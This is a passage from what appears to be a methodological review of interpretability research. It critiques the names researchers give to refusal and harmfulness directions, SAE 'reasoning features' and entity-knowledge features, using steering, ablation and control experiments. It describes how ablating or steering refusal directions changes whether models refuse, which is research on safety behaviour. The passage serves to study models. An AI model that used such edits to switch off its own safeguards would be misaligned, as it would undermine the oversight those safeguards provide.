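The harmfulness direction has worked better in practice. Zhao and colleagues used the clusters of activations at the end of the request to build a detector, Latent Guard, and tested it on harmful requests that come with persuasive arguments for answering them. On Qwen2, it classified 75 percent correctly, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a model trained specifically to detect unsafe content. This is good evidence that the activations carry information about harm even when the model's reply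 doesn't reflect it, but it doesn't show that this information controls the reply.

### Repeating the test with random directions

Orion Reblitz-Richardson tried the reply-inversion task on two newer models in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026). Steering along a harm direction reversed 33 percent of the replies from Qwen2.5-14B and 23 percent of those from Llama-3.1-8B. An earlier attempt had found no effect, which Reblitz-Richardson attributes to the size of the edit.

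The Llama result did not hold up in a controlled test. When Reblitz-Richardson matched the size of the edits and added random directions for comparison, the harm direction reversed none of Llama's replies and pushed them toward "safe", the opposite of what one would expect from its name. Reblitz-Richardson now bases the causal claim on Qwen alone.

This shows that the original finding is fragile but doesn't overturn it, because Zhao and colleagues used earlier models and their own directions. Even on Qwen, two thirds of the replies didn't change, so it is safer to write "steering along this direction can change the model's judgment of harm" than "this direction controls the model's judgment of harm". A team that repeats the task should report how often random directions reverse the reply, with separate figures for replies that were "No" and "Certainly" before the edit, since an edit that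 merely favored one word would reverse only one kind.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

So far "refusal" has meant turning down a harmful request, but models also turn down requests that are incomplete, that need abilities they lack, or that assume they have a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of eleven categories. Six concern safety, policy or professional advice, two concern things a model can't do, two concern unclear requests, and one covers harmless requests that sound alarming.

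The directions were clearly different. Cosine similarities between categories were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. Estimation error can't explain this, because directions computed from different samples of the same category had average similarities above 0.95. Subject matter might explain some of the difference, since average activations for prompts about hate speech and prompts about legal advice would differ even if the model declined both in exactly the same way.

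Joad and colleagues then steered three models along each direction. Their 200 test prompts included equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones, chosen so that the unedited model refused half of each. These are some of the results on Gemma-2-9B:

| Category that the direction came from | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Most common kind of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the model as a person | 100 | 97 | The model lacks the ability (100%) |
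| Incomplete requests | 92 | 94 | The request is unclear (76%) |
| Unsupported abilities | 98 | 97 | The model lacks the ability (100%) |
| Help with crimes | 100 | 100 | Safety or ethics (88%) |
| General safety | 100 | 100 | Safety or ethics (100%) |

Whichever direction Joad and colleagues used for steering, the model refused almost everything. They compare steering to a single control knob. Changing the direction mainly changed the wording of the refusal. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, the model replied in one case that it had no body to steal with, and in another that it couldn't understand the question.

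At these strengths, the refusal rates are close to 100 percent, which leaves little room for one direction to do better than another. Joad and colleagues also tried weaker edits and found much the same trade-off between refusing harmful and harmless requests, although most of the directions from non-safety categories took effect more gradually. But steering adds the same vector to every prompt, harmful or not, so any direction that encourages refusal will tend to raise both rates together. The shared trade-off may therefore result from steering, and need not mean that the model has only one way to refuse.

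The direction for incomplete requests was an exception on Qwen-7B. It left both rates at about 50 percent, where they had started, so it is hard to call it a refusal direction in that model.

The wording of the refusals is better evidence for several names, but it is informative only for the four directions from unclear requests and missing abilities. The test prompts for this comparison were harmful requests that the unedited model already refused, so we would expect refusals on safety grounds even without steering. On Gemma, all four directions changed the usual kind of refusal. On Llama-3-8B, only two did. On Qwen, two did, and a third mostly produced replies that weren't refusals. With 25 prompts per direction, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

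### One name or many

A little geometry shows how different directions can have nearly the same effect. Suppose each category's direction, with length one, is the sum of a shared part and a part of its own:

dᵢ = a·c + b·uᵢ, with a² + b² = 1.

Here c is the shared direction, and the uᵢ are at right angles to c and to one another. The similarity between any two categories is then a². If it is 0.5, a is about 0.71, so steering along any of the directions pushes the activations along c about 71 percent as hard as steering along c itself. That could easily be enough to make the model refuse, with uᵢ influencing how it words the refusal. (The pairs that are nearly at right angles don't fit this simple picture, since a would have to be close to zero for them.)

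SAE features give some support for a shared part. Joad and colleagues found a small core of features that were more active on refused requests in many categories, and a longer list of features specific to one or a few. The core is hard to name because the labels for several of its features changed with the dataset. A language model labeled them as harm when the examples came from a dataset of unsafe requests, and as missing abilities when the examples came from a dataset of other requests that a model should decline. If a feature is the same in both datasets, neither label fully describes it.

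The ablation results count against using a single name. In Gemma, removing any one of the eleven directions reversed at most 14 percent of refusals. Each direction can make the model refuse, but by this measure most refusals don't depend on any particular one.

Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more with the kind of harm than refusal directions do. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) also finds that refusals of harmful requests share a direction across tasks. But when the model mistakenly refuses harmless requests, their activations lie among those of the requests it answered for the same task. This counts against the prediction that activations should be high along a refusal direction whenever the model refuses, even by mistake. However, the comparison comes from a two-dimensional plot at the layer where the tasks differ most, which could hide a difference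 related to refusal.

The right name depends on the claim being made. "A direction that induces refusal" fits ten or eleven of Joad and colleagues' directions, depending on the model. "The refusal direction" implies that there is only one, which these results don't support. A name for what a direction represents should specify the kind of refusal it came from, as in "direction for declining incomplete requests", until the direction has passed tests on other kinds.

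### Cones of directions

Wollschläger and colleagues give further reason to doubt that there is a single refusal direction. They define a refusal direction by two properties: steering further along it should steadily raise the probability of refusal, and removing it should change the model's behavior on harmful requests but not on harmless ones. They then search for directions with both properties instead of using a difference between averages.

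They found whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone consists of every mixture

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ,

where the b's are directions at right angles to one another and no λ is negative. With two b's, the cone is a quarter of a plane, like the area between the hands of a clock at three. Every direction in it works, so there are infinitely many refusal directions by this definition. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions.

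Directions at right angles might still be parts of one mechanism, because an edit along one can change the activation along another in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore introduced a stricter condition, representational independence, which requires that editing along either direction not change the activation along the other anywhere in the model. They found several directions that meet this condition and concluded that more than one mechanism produces refusals.

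The cones are strong evidence that many directions can control refusal, but weaker evidence that the model has many representations of it, because of how the search worked. An optimizer that looks for directions with a certain effect on behavior will tend to find them, including some that are never active when the model runs normally. The researchers also used the original direction to produce the example refusals that guided the search, so the new directions were partly trained to imitate it.

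The same experiments show that the original direction affects more than refusal. Removing it lowered TruthfulQA scores by 3 to 8 points in all seven models for which Wollschläger and colleagues report them. On Gemma-2-9B the score fell from 61.1 to 52.8. A team that found the direction while studying truthfulness could have reported that 8-point drop and named the direction a truth direction. The directions from the new search had about 40 percent less effect on these scores, so at least part of the drop is specific to the original direction and not a result of removing refusal itself.

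### What refusal responds to in different models

The right name for a component may differ between models. Besides repeating the reply-inversion task, Reblitz-Richardson asked whether the refusal direction in four models responds to harm in particular or to moral content more broadly, such as whether an action is fair or honest.

The experiment used pairs of similarly worded requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's money and one for help managing it honestly. Reblitz-Richardson copied activations from one request to the other, but only the part along directions that separate morally loaded text from neutral text. Reblitz-Richardson then measured how far the refusal direction's activation moved, as a fraction of how far it moved when everything was copied, and took the same measure on a direction that separates approving from disapproving moral judgments for comparison.

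| Model | Effect of moral content on refusal | Effect of moral content on moral judgment | Effect of harm alone on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 |

On OLMo, copying more moral content kept moving the judgment direction but soon stopped moving the refusal direction, and a single harm direction did at least as well on refusal. On Llama, moral content moved refusal as much as it moved judgment, and harm alone accounted for noticeably less. Qwen's results fall in between, and Reblitz-Richardson draws no conclusion from them because only 19 pairs were usable. The evidence for the fourth model, GPT-OSS-20B, is only correlational. While the model reasons about a request, its refusal direction has a similarity of 0.49 to the harm direction and 0.13 to the remaining moral content.

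So "refusal responds to harm" is a fair description of OLMo but would be too narrow for Llama. The evidence is thin, however. OLMo's 42 pairs are too few to settle the difference between refusal and judgment, and one interval for that difference runs from −0.07 to 0.39. The experiment also measures activation along the refusal direction, not actual refusals. In a related test, OLMo refused only about 17 percent of the most harmful requests.

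Another result makes the name "refusal direction" harder to apply to OLMo. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the direction's contribution at one layer, the number of refusals among 100 harmful requests rose from 62 to 78. The model newly refused 33 requests and newly answered 17. Removing any of five random directions changed no decisions. The direction therefore passes the random control, but removing it at this layer increased refusals, when its name would lead readers to expect a decrease. A different edit to the same direction did reduce refusals in OLMo, so whether refusals rise or fall depends on how and where researchers make the edit.

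### The wording of a request

Harmful and harmless requests can also differ in phrasing. An informal experiment from 2026 tested whether a direction meant to separate refusal from compliance was responding to grammar instead. The experiment appeared in a forum post that the moderators rejected, and its evidence is weak, but its design is worth copying.

It is a factorial design, like the two-by-two table of subjects and formats for the truth component. Here each set of four sentences crosses wording with content:

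| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Request | An instruction to write a tutorial on making a bomb | An instruction to write a tutorial on making a candle |
| Statement | A sentence about how people can make bombs | A sentence about how people can make candles |

The analysis covered 20 such sets, or 80 sentences, and nine models. For each factor, it reports partial eta squared, which is the variation due to that factor divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. This averaged 0.638 for wording and 0.083 for content. The direction therefore responded mainly to whether a sentence was a request, and hardly to whether it was harmful.

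The two figures have different denominators, so their ratio doesn't support the post's claim that the effect of wording is eight times as large. Dividing each figure by one minus itself expresses both relative to the unexplained variation and gives about 1.76 and 0.09. By this rough calculation, wording accounts for about 19 times as much variation as content, which corresponds to a difference in averages about 4.4 times as large.

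Neither "refusal" nor "harmfulness" is a good name for this direction. A response to wording is consistent with the name "refusal", because only a request can be refused and a real refusal direction should be sensitive to whether there is one. But such a direction should also respond to harm much more strongly in requests than in statements, which is an interaction in statistical terms. The interaction here was 0.002 and was not statistically significant in any of the nine models.

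We can infer little from that about the direction Arditi and colleagues found, because they used a different procedure. They compared activations on harmful and harmless requests. When both sets of prompts are requests, as they largely are in this standard method, the effect of being a request should mostly cancel out in the subtraction. The informal experiment instead compared short reply phrases, such as "I can't" and "Of course", averaged the activations over all the tokens, and took the main axis along which the 15 pairs differed. Some of its nine models had no chat training and rarely refuse anything.

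The experiment's author anticipated this objection and computed a second direction from only harmful and harmless requests. It was still far more sensitive to wording (0.613) than to content (0.006). But this direction was also the main axis of variation among the pairs, not their average difference. Finding such an axis usually begins with subtracting the average, which would remove what all the harmful requests have in common. The result therefore doesn't show that models lack a direction for harm.

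The 80 sentences would make a better test of the standard direction. If "refusal" is the right name, the 20 harmful requests should stand out from the other 60 sentences. If the direction tracks harmfulness, values along it should be high for all 40 harmful sentences, including the statements. If it tracks wording, they should be high for all 40 requests, including the one about candles.

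## Activating the component without the behavior: reasoning

The 80 sentences about bombs and candles are one case of a more general test, in which researchers look for inputs that activate the component when the named behavior is absent, or that show the behavior when the component is inactive. Researchers have run such tests on a large scale with "reasoning features", SAE features named after a model's ability to work through a problem in steps.

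It is easy to mislabel a feature as a "reasoning feature" because models that reason have a recognizable style. A model can write out its intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers, and developers train "reasoning models" such as DeepSeek-R1 to do this at length. The resulting text is full of words like "wait", "but" and "let". A feature that is more active on this text than on ordinary web pages may be responding to the reasoning or only to these words.

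### Choosing features by vocabulary

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) began by comparing what DeepSeek-R1 writes while solving problems with reference solutions to the same problems. Among the words that the model uses much more often, they picked ten that seemed characteristic of reasoning. For example, "perhaps" suggests uncertainty, and "alternatively" suggests that the model is exploring another approach.

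They then trained an SAE with 65,536 features on one layer of a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 and gave each feature a score:

score = (share of activation near the ten words) × H^0.7 − (share of activation elsewhere)

A feature's share is its average activation divided by the total for all features. "Near" means from two tokens before a word to three tokens after it. H ranges from 0 (the feature is active around only one of the ten words) to 1 (it is equally active around all of them). Galichin and colleagues inspected the 200 highest-scoring features by hand and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

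To see whether these features affect reasoning, they steered with each one at twice its maximum activation. These are some of the results, with accuracy based on a majority vote among four answers:

| Feature | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) | Tokens per answer | MATH-500 accuracy (%) | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.3 | 12,400 | 93.2 | 3,900 |
| 61104 | 66.7 | 12,000 | 95.0 | 3,600 |
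| 4395 | 56.7 | 14,700 | 95.4 | 4,100 |
| 16778 | 56.7 | 14,100 | 94.0 | 4,700 |
| 3942 | 56.7 | 11,100 | 93.0 | 3,400 |

AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition with 30 problems, so the gain of 13.4 points for feature 61104 is four problems. The gains on MATH-500 are probably somewhat inflated, because most of these features were the best of the 46 on that same benchmark.

Another result from Galichin and colleagues is harder to explain by word detection alone. They trained an SAE on the base model, before its reasoning training, and then continued training the SAE on R1's written reasoning. A feature that merely detects "wait" should turn up there, since the base model is processing the same words. Only 4 percent of the 46 features did. When the SAE was trained with both the reasoning text and the reasoning model, 51 or 60 percent appeared, depending on the order of training. This suggests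 that many of the features depend on something the model learned in reasoning training, which could be how to reason or just when to write "wait". The comparison counts a feature as present only if some direction in the new SAE has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it, so it would miss a feature whose direction had changed too much between the models.

### A feature that starts the working

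He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, looked for a "reasoning mode" in six models. They asked each question twice, once telling the model to answer directly and once asking for a chain of thought, and compared the features at the first token of the answer. Then they gave the direct instruction again and steered with the most promising features at that first token only. In the two Llama models, a single feature was enough. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose enormously:

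| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, steered | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5% (17 tokens) | 73.3% (83 tokens) | 79.3% (234 tokens) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7% (12 tokens) | 88.8% (53 tokens) | 96.1% (268 tokens) |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% (32 tokens) | 60.0% (141 tokens) | 61.1% (421 tokens) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4% (6 tokens) | 74.0% (243 tokens) | 78.1% (193 tokens) |

Steering Llama-3.1-8B with random features gave an average of only 26.1 percent, so the effect is specific to the chosen feature. But the direct instruction is to answer "without explanations", which leaves the model no room to write down a calculation, and steering makes it write one anyway. In one example from He and colleagues, the most probable first tokens without steering include "$" and "16", while with steering the most probable is "Let". A model that has written "Let" will usually go on to write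 a worked solution, which it could already do without steering. The feature may therefore only start an explanation. He and colleagues don't report what happens when the model's answer begins with "Let" without steering.

The researchers tested whether the feature responds to the style of a chain of thought. They told the model to restate the problem step by step, using words like "First" and "Therefore", but to do no calculation. The feature was even less active than with the direct instruction, while prompts such as "think carefully" activated it strongly. This is good evidence against a general detector of step-by-step phrasing, but weaker evidence against a feature that promotes one way of opening a solution, because a restatement of the problem would open differently.

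The feature's normal activity fits the name less well. Over 200 problems, its peak activation early in the answer correlated only 0.14 with whether the prompt asked for a chain of thought, so the prompt accounted for about 2 percent of the variation. The peak barely correlated with whether the answer was right. With chain-of-thought prompts, the average peak was 0.10 and the standard deviation 0.41, as one would expect if the feature were at or near zero on most problems and clearly active on a few. If so, Llama usually reasons without it. He and colleagues have strong evidence that the feature can control reasoning, but much less evidence that Llama normally uses it to reason.

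He and colleagues' best evidence that a model uses such features comes from another model, Qwen3-4B. When they suppressed the contributions of 25 features while the model wrote a chain of thought, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1 to 12.1 percent. The average answer grew from 421 to 479 tokens, which they take as a sign that the edit damaged the reasoning and didn't just shorten the text.

However, another possible explanation is that a token limit cut off many of the suppressed answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same model's unedited chains of thought averaged 510 tokens with a standard deviation of only 12. Their lengths would be unlikely to vary so little unless a limit of about 512 tokens had cut most of them off. That would also explain why the model scored 18.8 percent, less than the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. If the same limit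 applied on GSM8K, where the suppressed answers averaged 479 tokens, most of them came close to it, and many may have ended before the model gave a result. Counting the unfinished answers would show whether this happened.

The result on a logic task is more convincing. Accuracy fell from 98.8 to 62.8 percent, and the answers became somewhat shorter. Some answers on this task clearly ran past 512 tokens. He et al. don't report suppressing random features, so general damage to the model could explain the drop. They say they don't claim to have isolated a reasoning mechanism.

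### Three criteria for a reasoning feature

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tried to find inputs that would show such names to be wrong. They set three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature:

- It is active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text.
- It stays inactive on ordinary text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore".
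- It stays active when someone rewrites the reasoning in a different style without changing the logic.

To find candidates that meet the first criterion, they used two collections of written reasoning, one of hard mathematics problems and one of questions on many subjects. They compared each with ordinary web text. For every feature they took the highest activation in each passage of 64 tokens and computed Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation:

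d = (average on reasoning text − average on web text) / standard deviation

They kept the 100 features with the largest d as candidates. They repeated this in 22 configurations, which differed in model, layer, collection of reasoning text or ranking method. In the 14 main configurations, the candidates' average d ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, so the candidates did separate the two kinds of text.

The candidates depended heavily on the collection, though. In the six Gemma-3 layers for which Ma and colleagues report the overlap, the two lists of 100 features had between 11 and 32 in common, far more than the one or so expected by chance. But Campbell and Fiske's convergent evidence would require different ways of finding reasoning features to agree, and most of the features on each list were missing from the other.

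### Inserting a few tokens

The second criterion requires text that has the words but not the reasoning. For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues found the tokens on which it was most active, then inserted a few of them into web text, usually three in a passage of 64 tokens. They tried eight ways of inserting them, such as putting the tokens at the start, scattering them, or adding short phrases, and compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones. They classified the feature based on the method that had the largest effect.

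In the main configurations, between 45 and 90 percent of the candidates became measurably more active. In all 22, the range is 43 to 96 percent. These percentages include small effects, so it helps to separate them. Adding up the 14 main configurations gives 1,400 candidates, with some features counted twice because they appear on both lists:

| Effect of the inserted tokens | Cohen's d | Share of candidates |
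|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 44% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Negligible | below 0.2, or not significant | 26% |

If activations followed a bell curve, a d of 0.2 would mean that a randomly chosen altered passage activates the feature more than a randomly chosen unaltered one 56 percent of the time. The figure would be 50 percent if the tokens had no effect and 71 percent with a d of 0.8. A feature in the "small" row responds slightly to the tokens and may respond much more to something else.

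The large effects are hard to reconcile with the name. In one layer of Gemma-3-4B, inserting a few tokens moved the candidate features more than real reasoning did. The average d was 1.40 for inserting tokens and 0.91 between mathematical reasoning and web text. The 1.40 is biased upward because it comes from the best of eight attempts, but with 500 passages on each side, luck could explain only a small part of the difference.

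Averages can also hide differences among features. In a layer of Gemma-3-12B, a few features with very high activations dominate the mean, which was 417 on web text, 550 after the insertion and 558 on reasoning text. The medians were 26, 69 and 144. The inserted tokens therefore closed nearly the whole gap in the mean but only about a third of the gap in the median.

Ma and colleagues compared the altered passages with unaltered ones, but they don't describe a control with random words inserted. It would be worth adding, because three stray words at the start of a passage make it odd as well as more like reasoning.

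### Counterexamples written by a language model

Some candidate features hardly responded to the inserted tokens, so Ma and colleagues gave them a harder test. They showed Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, the text on which a feature was most active and asked it to guess what the feature detects. Gemini then wrote two kinds of passage. The first had the suspected pattern but no reasoning, and counted as a false positive if the feature's activation exceeded half of its maximum on the reasoning samples. The second rewrote real reasoning in a different style, and counted as a false negative if activation stayed below 5 percent of that maximum. Gemini wrote five of each per round and received the results, stopping after ten rounds or once it had three false positives and three false negatives.

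Ma and colleagues tested 248 features this way in the main configurations, and none passed. Another 126 tests in the remaining configurations gave the same result. They report the number of search rounds for 153 features. Three quarters of these took one or two rounds, and three features took all ten.

In the published examples, one feature was active on phrases like "I can first multiply 63 by 4". Gemini found that it was also strongly active on a passage about packing china, in which the speaker needs to "wrap the plates separately" and will "cushion the cups individually". Another feature was active on a child's subtraction problem written in the first person ("I need to examine the provided numbers"), but not on an impersonal version in which Jane starts with 7 stickers, gives away 4, and subtracting gives the number left. "First-person planning" would be a better name than "reasoning".

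Some of the counterexamples are weaker. Someone who decides to wrap plates separately so that they don't break is arguably doing practical reasoning. And some of the rewritten passages lost the reasoning along with the style. One reads "Healthcare benefits significantly from machine learning integration" and then lists applications. A genuine reasoning feature should be inactive on that passage, so the passage is not evidence against such a feature. A person would need to check whether each rewritten passage still contains the reasoning steps.

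The test also needs a positive control, a feature that ought to pass. A thorough search can probably find odd inputs that activate almost any feature, including one with an accurate name. Ma and colleagues don't report running the procedure on a feature whose meaning is well established. Until someone does, "none of 248" could partly reflect how hard the test is to pass.

### Why sparsity favors the words

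Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why an SAE might pick up the words even if the model represents the reasoning too. Suppose that the activation on a piece of reasoning has two parts:

h = a·v + b·g

Here v is the direction of a cue that occurs in nearly all reasoning, such as the word "wait", and a is its strength. The second part, b·g, is everything that varies between pieces of reasoning. It is spread randomly over k − 1 other directions, all at right angles to v and to one another, and b is its typical total length.

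The SAE has to describe h with a short list of numbers, z. Ma and colleagues assume that it already has exactly the right directions, so only the penalty for using them can cause a loss. It chooses z to minimize

(squared error of the reconstruction) + λ·(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₖ|),

where λ is the strength of the sparsity penalty. Because the directions are at right angles, each number can be worked out separately. If the activation along a direction is x, the best z is x moved toward zero by λ/2. If x is smaller than λ/2 in size, the best z is exactly zero.

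The cue has all its strength in one direction, so it loses λ/2 once. The varied part is split up, with a typical size of only b/√(k − 1) in each direction, and has to clear the same threshold in every one of them. The ratio of the threshold to that typical size is

u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b).

Take b = 1 and λ = 0.5, which makes the threshold 0.25. With 16 directions, the typical size is also 0.25, so u = 1 and about 32 percent of the values clear the threshold. With 100 directions the typical size is 0.1, so u = 2.5 and only about 1.2 percent do. Those that clear it are reduced as well. The theorem states that the share of the varied part that survives, measured by squared length, is on average at most

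√(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u.

The proof also contains an exact expression for this share, which is considerably smaller:

| Directions (k − 1) | u | Upper bound | Exact share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 48% | 15% |
| 36 | 1.5 | 17% | 4.6% |
| 64 | 2 | 5.4% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.4% | 0.24% |

If the cue is as strong as the whole varied part, so that a is also 1, the cue shrinks from 1 to 0.75 and keeps 56 percent of its squared length, regardless of the number of directions. A researcher who compares features on reasoning and web text would then find almost only the cue.

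The argument assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own, so the theorem can't be used to determine whether such a direction exists. If a model had one direction that was active whenever it reasoned, an SAE could keep that direction as easily as it keeps "wait". Real SAEs also learn their directions during training, and could learn some that cover common combinations of the varied part. Ma and colleagues rightly present the model as a motivation for their tests.

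### How far the failures reach

Ma and colleagues set a strict standard for calling a feature a reasoning feature. A feature fails if it is active on expressions of doubt in general, even if "expressed uncertainty" would be an accurate name for it. Some of the features that Galichin and colleagues describe in terms of uncertainty might keep that name and lose only the name "reasoning".

Ma and colleagues used the same SAE on the same layer, but they chose 100 candidates by their own method and don't report how many of the 46 features were among them. Inserted tokens had at least a small effect on 77 of the candidates from mathematical reasoning and on 59 of those from the broader collection. These results make the original names doubtful but don't establish whether any particular name is wrong.

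Another objection is that all of these tests use text that the model reads. Someone can read "wait, let me check" without checking anything, and a feature that takes part in reasoning might be active only when the model has a problem to solve. Reading and writing differ less for a language model than for a person, because the model runs the same computation to predict the next token in both cases. But a 64-token passage about packing china gives the model no problem to solve. He and colleagues measured activation while the model was writing its own answers. An even better test would combine the two methods by instructing the model to avoid the suspected phrases while it solves problems and checking whether the feature is still active.

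Ma and colleagues say their results don't exclude the possibility that reasoning is spread over many features, none of which would pass alone. But a group of features has to pass the same kind of test, and one group has already done badly. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on reasoning that had earned a high or a low reward in training, and found a subset of features that clearly separated the two. However, 99 percent of the high-reward solutions had a boxed final answer, compared with 69 percent of the low-reward ones, so the features may have been detecting complete solutions rather than good reasoning.

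One classifier used only text length, whether the reasoning section had ended, and whether there was a boxed answer. It ranked a good solution above a bad one 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A classifier based on word counts reached 75 to 83 percent. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly track whether a solution is complete.

Ma and colleagues' steering experiment adds little in either direction. They steered Gemma-3-12B with its three top candidates from one layer, at twice the maximum activation:

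| Feature | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.7 | 37.9 |
| 1053 | 20.0 | 13.6 |
| 0 | 10.0 | 20.2 |
| 578 | 26.7 | 33.3 |

They describe the results as minimal changes or degradations, but a fall from 37.9 to 13.6 percent is large. The fall doesn't show that feature 1053 is needed for reasoning, because a score so far below the 25 percent expected from guessing suggests that many replies contained no valid answer, and there were no random features for comparison. Galichin and colleagues got improvements on another model with the same formula and strength, and testing three features at one strength isn't enough to explain the difference.

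### Longer answers

When steering with a "reasoning feature" raises a model's score, the cause may be longer output. The feature may make the model write "wait" more often, so that it continues where it would have stopped and catches some of its mistakes. In that case, the higher score comes from reasoning the model does anyway, and anything else that kept it writing would have the same effect.

An easy way to test this is to insert the word without changing the model's activations. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, did so with three reasoning models, including the one that Galichin and colleagues steered. Each time a model was about to end its reasoning, they replaced the ending with "Wait" and let it continue. The smallest model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 82.2 to 87.3 percent as its reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens. With more insertions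 it fell, reaching 70.3 percent at about 16,000 tokens. The other two models also improved at first and then got worse. Inserting "Wait" can therefore sometimes raise accuracy as much as a five-point gain from steering.

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) compared a word directly with the edit that promotes it. They kept a mathematics model's weights fixed and trained a single steering vector at its last layer, using rewards for correct answers. The vector closed more than half of the gap between the original model and a fully retrained one. Anyone who knew only that result could easily have called the vector a reasoning vector.

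A vector added at the last layer can only make some tokens more likely and others less likely, because no layers come after it. This vector promoted "To" the most, mainly as the first word of the answer. When Sinii and colleagues removed the vector and added "To" to the end of each prompt instead, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's own gain. In a Llama model the word was "Step", and adding it worked better than the vector with one way of choosing tokens.

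A vector at the second-to-last layer improved the mathematics model further, and part of its effect came from how the last layer processed it. The first word therefore doesn't explain everything steering can do, but it explains enough that He and colleagues' feature, which makes "Let" the most likely first word, needs the same comparison.

Another approach is to give both models the same number of tokens. If steering doubles the length of an answer, the unedited model should get as many tokens, used in whatever way works best. Otherwise the steered model is compared with one that stops early, which is much easier to beat. Ghosal and colleagues gave their smallest model a budget of 16,000 tokens and compared two ways of using it, extending one line of reasoning with "Wait" and taking a majority vote over several independent answers. On GSM8K, the vote was about 22 points more accurate.

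*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) reports a similar comparison. The researchers replaced the model's usual reasoning with one sentence saying that it had finished thinking, so it went straight to its solution. At equal token budgets, the model did better this way than when it was allowed to think. A model can evidently solve problems without much of the text that researchers use to find reasoning features.

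It is less clear whether the characteristic words matter. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!* (2025) reports that blocking "Wait", "Hmm", "Alternatively" and similar words while a model writes made its reasoning more efficient and kept performance acceptable. But Galichin and colleagues removed their ten words and report that the words do contribute to reasoning. If a model can reason well without them, a feature chosen for its activity around those words may be inactive for much of the reasoning.

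A team can combine the comparisons in one experiment. Suppose an unedited model scores 60 percent with an average of 2,000 tokens per answer, and steering raises this to 68 percent with 3,000. The team then inserts "wait" into the unedited model's reasoning until it also averages 3,000 tokens, and it scores 66 percent. Only two of the eight points can then be attributed to the feature, and the team should use new problems to check whether those two are due to chance.

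Steering feature 61104 gave Galichin and colleagues their best result, and answer length can't explain it. Accuracy rose on all three benchmarks while answers were slightly shorter than the unedited model's, so the steered model would also score higher under the same token limit. Across their features, longer answers didn't reliably accompany larger gains. The result for feature 61104 still needs to be tested on more than 30 competition problems and compared with the results of steering random features at the same strength.

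## Testing whether the model relies on the component: known and unknown entities

Steering at twice a feature's maximum activation, as in the reasoning experiments, shows what happens at values the feature never reaches by itself. But a name like "reasoning feature" also describes what the feature does at ordinary values. The next test is to set the component only to values in its natural range and check whether the behavior still changes. Researchers have done this most thoroughly for two features that seem to track whether a model knows the person or thing in a question.

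### Features for known and unknown entities

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 2B to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if the model got every fact wrong.

For each SAE feature, they measured how often it was active on the last token of unknown entities' names and subtracted how often it was active on the last token of known ones. A feature's score was the smallest difference across the four kinds of entity, so a feature that worked only for athletes would score low. The highest-scoring feature is active on "Michael Joordan" and on the film title "20 Angry Men". With the subtraction reversed, the highest-scoring feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men".

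The chat version of Gemma sometimes declines to answer a question because it lacks the knowledge, which Che and Li call knowledge abstention. This differs from refusing a harmful request. When Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat model along the unknown-entity feature, it abstained on nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities and also declined to answer a question about a famous basketball player. Steering along the known-entity feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist.

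These edits were very large. The vector that Ferrando and colleagues added was about twice as long as the activation vector itself.

### Staying inside the natural range

Che and Li repeated the steering on 400 questions about unknown entities, and abstention rose from 33 to 79 percent. (With the original scoring rule, which looks for typical phrases, the second figure would have been 92.) They then took another 400 questions and set the unknown-entity feature to a chosen value at the last token of the entity's name:

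| Edit | Feature's activation | Abstention |
|---|---|---|
| None | Median 4.8, maximum 31.7 | 37.0% |
| Set near the top of the natural range | 15.5 | 38.5% |
| Set to the value that the published steering reaches | 117.8 | 49.0% |

Setting the feature to 15.5, about the 95th percentile of its values without intervention, added 1.5 points. The interval runs from −1.2 to 4.2, so the true effect could be zero.

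Comparing this 1.5 with the 46 points from the published steering would be misleading, because that edit also changes every token after the name, up to the end of the prompt. At a single token, even the extreme value adds only 12 points. Most of the 46 points therefore depend on the other tokens, which the natural-range test doesn't cover.

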